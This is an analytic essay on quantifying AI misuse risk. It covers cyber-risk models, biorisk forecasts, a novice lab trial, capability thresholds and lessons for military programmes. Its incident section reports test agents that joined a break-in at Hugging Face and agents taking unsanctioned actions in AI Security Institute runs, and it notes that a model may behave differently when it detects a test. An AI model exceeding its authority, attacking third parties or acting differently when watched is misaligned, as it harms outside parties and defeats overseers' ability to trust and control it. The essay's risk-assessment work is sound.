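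*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. It sorts the attackers using the five-level operational capacity (OC) scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on preventing theft of the files that contain a model's parameters. The scale runs from OC1, attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states.

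RAND's levels describe operations, so two attacks by the same state can have different levels. This avoids a fault of the Defense Science Board's tiers, which rank every attack by a given actor equally. But Murray and colleagues use RAND's levels to rank actors, defining an OC3 actor as one that carries out operations up to OC3.

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, the researchers split it into steps using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the tactics that intruders use. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds, assuming the previous one did, and the researchers multiply these estimates. The researchers did not use attack trees because a tree describes one network, and they wanted estimates for many kinds of victims. An attack tree suits a drone programme better because the programme has one known system.

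As in the earlier pilot on malware, experts estimate how likely each step is to succeed with help from a model that can solve a certain hacking task. The tasks come from Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. When a stronger model appears, analysts can look up a new estimate without consulting the experts again. However, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimates for phishing depend on how well a model solves hacking tasks.

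### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts followed the IDEA protocol and covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone could require 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five personas of one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had a human expert check for implausible answers.

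On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When these estimates are multiplied together, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The experts also disagreed with each other more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no fixed upper limit.

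In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised expected harm. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a top state, it appeared to lower it. The language model's stated reason was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from the arithmetic. For quantities, the researchers use a distribution with the mean

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

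The language model often narrowed skewed ranges, which can lower expected harm even when the best guess stays the same. Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 2 but could be anywhere from 1 to 15. The mean is (1 + 4 × 2 + 15)/6 = 4. If the language model keeps the 2 but gives a range of only 1 to 4, the mean drops to 2.2 and expected harm nearly halves.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and models have improved a great deal since October 2025. Their method is more useful for finding out which factor matters most. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the increase is the logarithm of its own gain divided by the sum of all the logarithms. If the number of attackers grows by half and their chance of success doubles, success accounts for

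ln 2 / (ln 1.5 + ln 2) = 63%

of the increase. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, so a defender can't concentrate on the number of attacks and ignore their quality.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Biology has even less data than cybercrime. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then how that chance would change under various assumptions.

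| Assumption | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

Conditional forecasts show how much the experts expect each safeguard to reduce the risk. They also make it possible to check part of the experts' reasoning against later events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

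Anyone who accepted the panel's figures should then have put the risk near 1.5%. But a later survey suggests that forecasters didn't. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people after o3's result, and the median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two panels differed, and the second question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. Forecasters may have come to doubt that the test meant much, or a capability may seem more alarming when it is hypothetical. A drone programme could have the same problem if its panel says that a stolen copy of the model would triple the chance of an attack, then barely changes its estimate after a theft.

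Other panels give much higher estimates for other events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, participants gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, assuming business as usual. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. The dollar threshold may be relatively low. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Experts who agree about AI could therefore give very different answers depending on whether they were thinking of deaths or money.

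### A trial with 153 novices

Because researchers can't experiment with epidemics, they can instead measure whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a full laboratory but almost no instructions, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

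The main measure was success in all three core tasks. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with a large benefit or none. A rough calculation suggests that, with so few successes, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate more often than not.

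People with language models showed some signs of benefit, doing better in four of the five tasks and usually getting further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical one, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the main one, so it deserves less weight.

The measured benefit of AI can be much larger in computer-based tasks than in physical ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. RAND's patches for hiding vehicles showed a similar gap between tests on stored images and the field test. In both fields, success on a computer is weak evidence about the physical step that follows.

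The trial also gave forecasters a rare chance to compare their predictions with a result, because Parry and colleagues had collected the predictions before anyone knew the outcome.

| Group | Median prediction, internet only | Median prediction, with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

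The virologists knew the most about the work but did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be chance. Still, a weapons programme should take the result seriously, because its machine-learning engineers may likewise overestimate how easily a foreign army could design a pattern that fools a detector. It could add a few generalists with good forecasting records to the panel at little cost.

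Learning the result changed opinions only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the likelihood of a large outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable because this was one trial of one kind of attacker, and it provides little evidence about a trained biologist or a team.

Such trials also go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and its 2025 result can't be used as an upper limit on how much a model released in late 2026 could help a beginner. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and reports that four people worked on it for over a year. A METR researcher who worked on the trial proposes running two a year, with quicker benchmark tests for each model in between.

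### The cost that AI removes from an attack

Google DeepMind estimates how much AI helps cyber attackers by asking which steps of an attack it makes faster, cheaper or easier. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) began with more than 12,000 instances of people trying to use AI in cyber attacks. From these and records of past incidents, they chose seven typical attacks, such as phishing and the use of unknown software flaws. They then used breach records and experts' estimates of how demanding each step is relative to the others to find each attack's bottlenecks, the steps that take the most time, money or skill.

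They compare the seven attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. If AI makes one step cheaper, the effect on the cost of the whole attack depends on that step's share of the total. In an invented example, an attack costs $100,000, of which $60,000 is spent on finding and exploiting a flaw and $20,000 on avoiding detection. Halving the cost of avoiding detection would cut the total by 10%, while halving the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw would cut it by 30%.

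Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges that covered the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks such as avoiding detection, but in only 6% of attempts to exploit flaws. The researchers concluded that the model mainly offered attackers speed and scale. The scores are far out of date, but the method can still be used on newer models.

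A planner could build a similar basket for attacks on military AI from ledgers like the one for attack B. The basket would also have to include the army's alternatives, which DeepMind's framework doesn't compare directly. A defender who knows that phishing has become cheaper still knows little about whether attackers will switch to it from another method.

### Thresholds in place of probabilities

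Most frontier developers base their decisions on capability thresholds. A threshold describes a dangerous capability that a model might have, and the developer promises stronger safeguards if tests show that the model has it. Anterola and colleagues describe OpenAI's two thresholds for cyber attacks. A model is "High" if, for example, it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

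Google DeepMind instead refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which depends on what attackers would do with the model as well as on what it can do. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold but not DeepMind's. Anthropic put off defining a cyber threshold, then dropped the category in the February 2026 version of its policy. It still tests for cyber capability, but has no stated result that would trigger safeguards.

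Like the table-top score, a threshold measures what is feasible and leaves out who would try it. Murray and colleagues object that developers who use thresholds never measure the risk itself, so they can't show how much a safeguard reduces it. Developers could reply that intent is too hard to estimate and that outsiders can at least check a test result. Anterola and colleagues note that many of the tests are internal and proprietary, which weakens the second part of that reply.

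Developers often express the result as a failure to rule something out. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and in September it placed the model there. Such a statement is compatible with a probability of 2% or 60%. For deciding on a safeguard, that may not matter. If a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent half of a $10 billion loss, the break-even probability is

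$10 million / (0.5 × $10 billion) = 0.2%,

and a developer who can't rule out a capability may well think the loss likelier than that. But a developer with ten such risks and one safety team can't rank them this way, because "cannot rule out" may apply to all ten.

It has also become harder to rule out risks. Developers used to cite biology benchmarks as evidence of safety, because their models scored worse than experts. As METR observes, models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so the scores can no longer show that a model is safe, though they don't show that it is dangerous.

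The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Touzet and colleagues note that it explicitly calls on signatories to model systemic risks, which include cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they can give the estimate in numbers, bands or words. A developer could therefore comply by placing each risk in a cell of a risk matrix, and the estimate would have the faults of that method.

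Anterola and colleagues try to translate thresholds into expected harm, using the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage from each. They multiply the result by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be above 1 when anyone can download the parameters. They call their values illustrative, and for biological weapons they find the evidence too limited to support any number.

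### What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 can support

Real events have begun to supply some data. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to carry out much of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Frontier assessors can now treat it as settled that a state would try this, but they can't calculate a rate from the report, because Anthropic can count only the campaigns that used its own model and that it noticed. The case also provides little evidence about attacks A and B, since the group used AI as a tool against ordinary computers, as the LAMEHUG malware did.

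In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It would be wrong to conclude that 58% of AI agents will attack a third party if they get the chance. The agents were exchanging messages, so what one did affected the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two of them, the formula used earlier for experts who share sources gives

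1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.5) ≈ 2,

so the 1,200 agents are worth about two independent observations. For most purposes the breach counts as one event. It is good evidence that such a thing can happen, and poor evidence of how often.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, which looks more like a frequency. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval is about 4% to 15%. The rate applies only to those models on those tasks with those permissions. A customer whose AI agent books travel can't assume that it will exceed its authority 8% of the time, and an air force can't apply the figure to a vehicle detector, which only labels imagery. If the air force used a similar agent to plan drone flights, the count would be a reasonable starting point for deciding how many test runs to pay for.

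None of these counts gives a base rate for adversaries' attacks on AI. The espionage campaign was an attempt by an adversary, but its target was not a model. The other two concern actions that AI agents took with no adversary directing them.

### What each side can observe

| Quantity | Military programme | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by an adversary | Classified intelligence on particular states | Usage logs from its own service |
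| Chance of success | Red-team trials on the actual system | Benchmarks, simulated networks and trials with volunteers |
| The model's own behaviour | Tests on recorded video | Repeated test runs |
| Harm | Loss of a mission, which commanders can judge | Harm to the public, which may have no clear upper limit |

A model's behaviour is the easiest of these to measure, because a developer can repeat a test thousands of times and count the failures, which nobody can do with a foreign government's decision. This gives frontier assessors an advantage when the danger comes from the model itself, though a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it. They lose the advantage when the danger comes from people misusing the model, because the number of attackers depends on human decisions and is as hard to estimate as the attempt probability for attack A.

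Usage logs show what attackers typed, sometimes during an attack, but not what they do after switching to another company's model or downloading one. Intelligence may reveal a plan before anyone acts on it, but it covers few adversaries and may be wrong or deliberately planted. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* argues that risk models should combine usage data, incident reports, capability tests and uplift studies. It adds that researchers have barely explored the limits of expert elicitation.

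### What each field could borrow

Military programmes could use randomised trials to measure how much an asset would help an attacker. To test how much a stolen copy of the recogniser would help with attack B, for example, an air force could give the copy to half of its red teams, chosen at random, and have all of them design patterns. An ordinary red-team test shows only whether a team with the copy can succeed, not how much the copy helps. Few programmes have more than a handful of red teams, so volunteers with some engineering training might have to stand in for them, and the result would need the same caution as the novice trial.

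They could also ask panels in advance how a test result would change their estimates. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a later trial found 25% success with language models and 5% without. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. For the drone, a coordinator could ask how likely the panel would consider attack A if half of the altered images got past screening. If no result would change an expert's estimate, the programme has no reason to pay for the test to inform that expert.

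The "or" formula in attack trees overstates the chance of success when an attacker can make only one attempt. A smaller borrowing, the "choice" joint that Murray and colleagues use alongside "and" and "or", would correct this. It covers cases where any of several methods would work but the attacker can try only one.

Frontier developers could measure how much misuse they miss, as an air force can with staged attacks. A developer could have testers pose as criminals on its service and count how many its monitors flag. If the monitors caught 12 of 60, the detection rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 32%. From a log of 500 known attempts, the developer would then estimate about 2,500 in all, or perhaps 1,500 to 4,600. Without such a test, a rise in detected misuse could mean more criminals or just better monitoring.

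Developers could also state probability and confidence separately, as intelligence analysts do. The phrase "cannot rule out" mixes the two, since it may mean that the danger is fairly likely or that the tests were poor. Readers could tell which if developers gave a probability and explained how good the evidence is and what would change the estimate.

### Objections to the numbers in both fields

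Critics of numerical estimates say that a figure such as 0.3% or 31% makes a guess look like a measurement. Murray and colleagues reply that data can show a numerical estimate to be wrong in a way that isn't possible with a verbal one. If a model predicts that AI will increase cyber damage tenfold and damage stays flat, the model needs revising, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase is compatible with almost any outcome. This argument works well for cybercrime because there is a lot of damage to measure, although even there the yearly total is uncertain by a factor of ten.

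The reply is much weaker for rare events. If the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 0.997¹⁰ = 97%. If the yearly chance is 1.5%, the chance of ten years without one is 86%. A decade without such an epidemic would therefore favour the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.13, which would hardly persuade anyone who believed the higher one, and estimates for attack A are at least as hard to check.

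Uplift models have a further problem with attacks that nobody has tried. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking equipment at a uranium processing plant. If the baseline is zero attackers and zero attempts, any multiple of it is zero. The public record also contains no attacks on fielded military models, so a planner can't scale it up to account for better technology. The planner needs an absolute number, from a panel or from a model of how the adversary chooses.

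Most estimates in both fields also treat defences as fixed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks. Attackers respond to changes in defences too. If one developer tightens its safeguards, some of its criminal users will switch to a rival's model, much as the hostile state might turn from poisoned images to painted vehicles. The developer would then see less misuse in its logs, even though that misuse had only moved elsewhere.

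Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. Developers can't currently give such guarantees about the behaviour of a frontier model or a drone's recogniser, because they train these models instead of designing each part, and can't fully explain what the models do. They can give firmer guarantees about the surrounding system, for instance by requiring a human to confirm every target.

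Finally, developers have a stake in the risk estimate, as the drone's contractor does, because a developer that finds its model too dangerous may have to delay a release. Anterola and colleagues warn that if one company adopts a weaker threshold, its competitors come under pressure to follow. Independent auditors can reduce this bias, but only if they can see the tests, the logs and the reasons behind each judgment.
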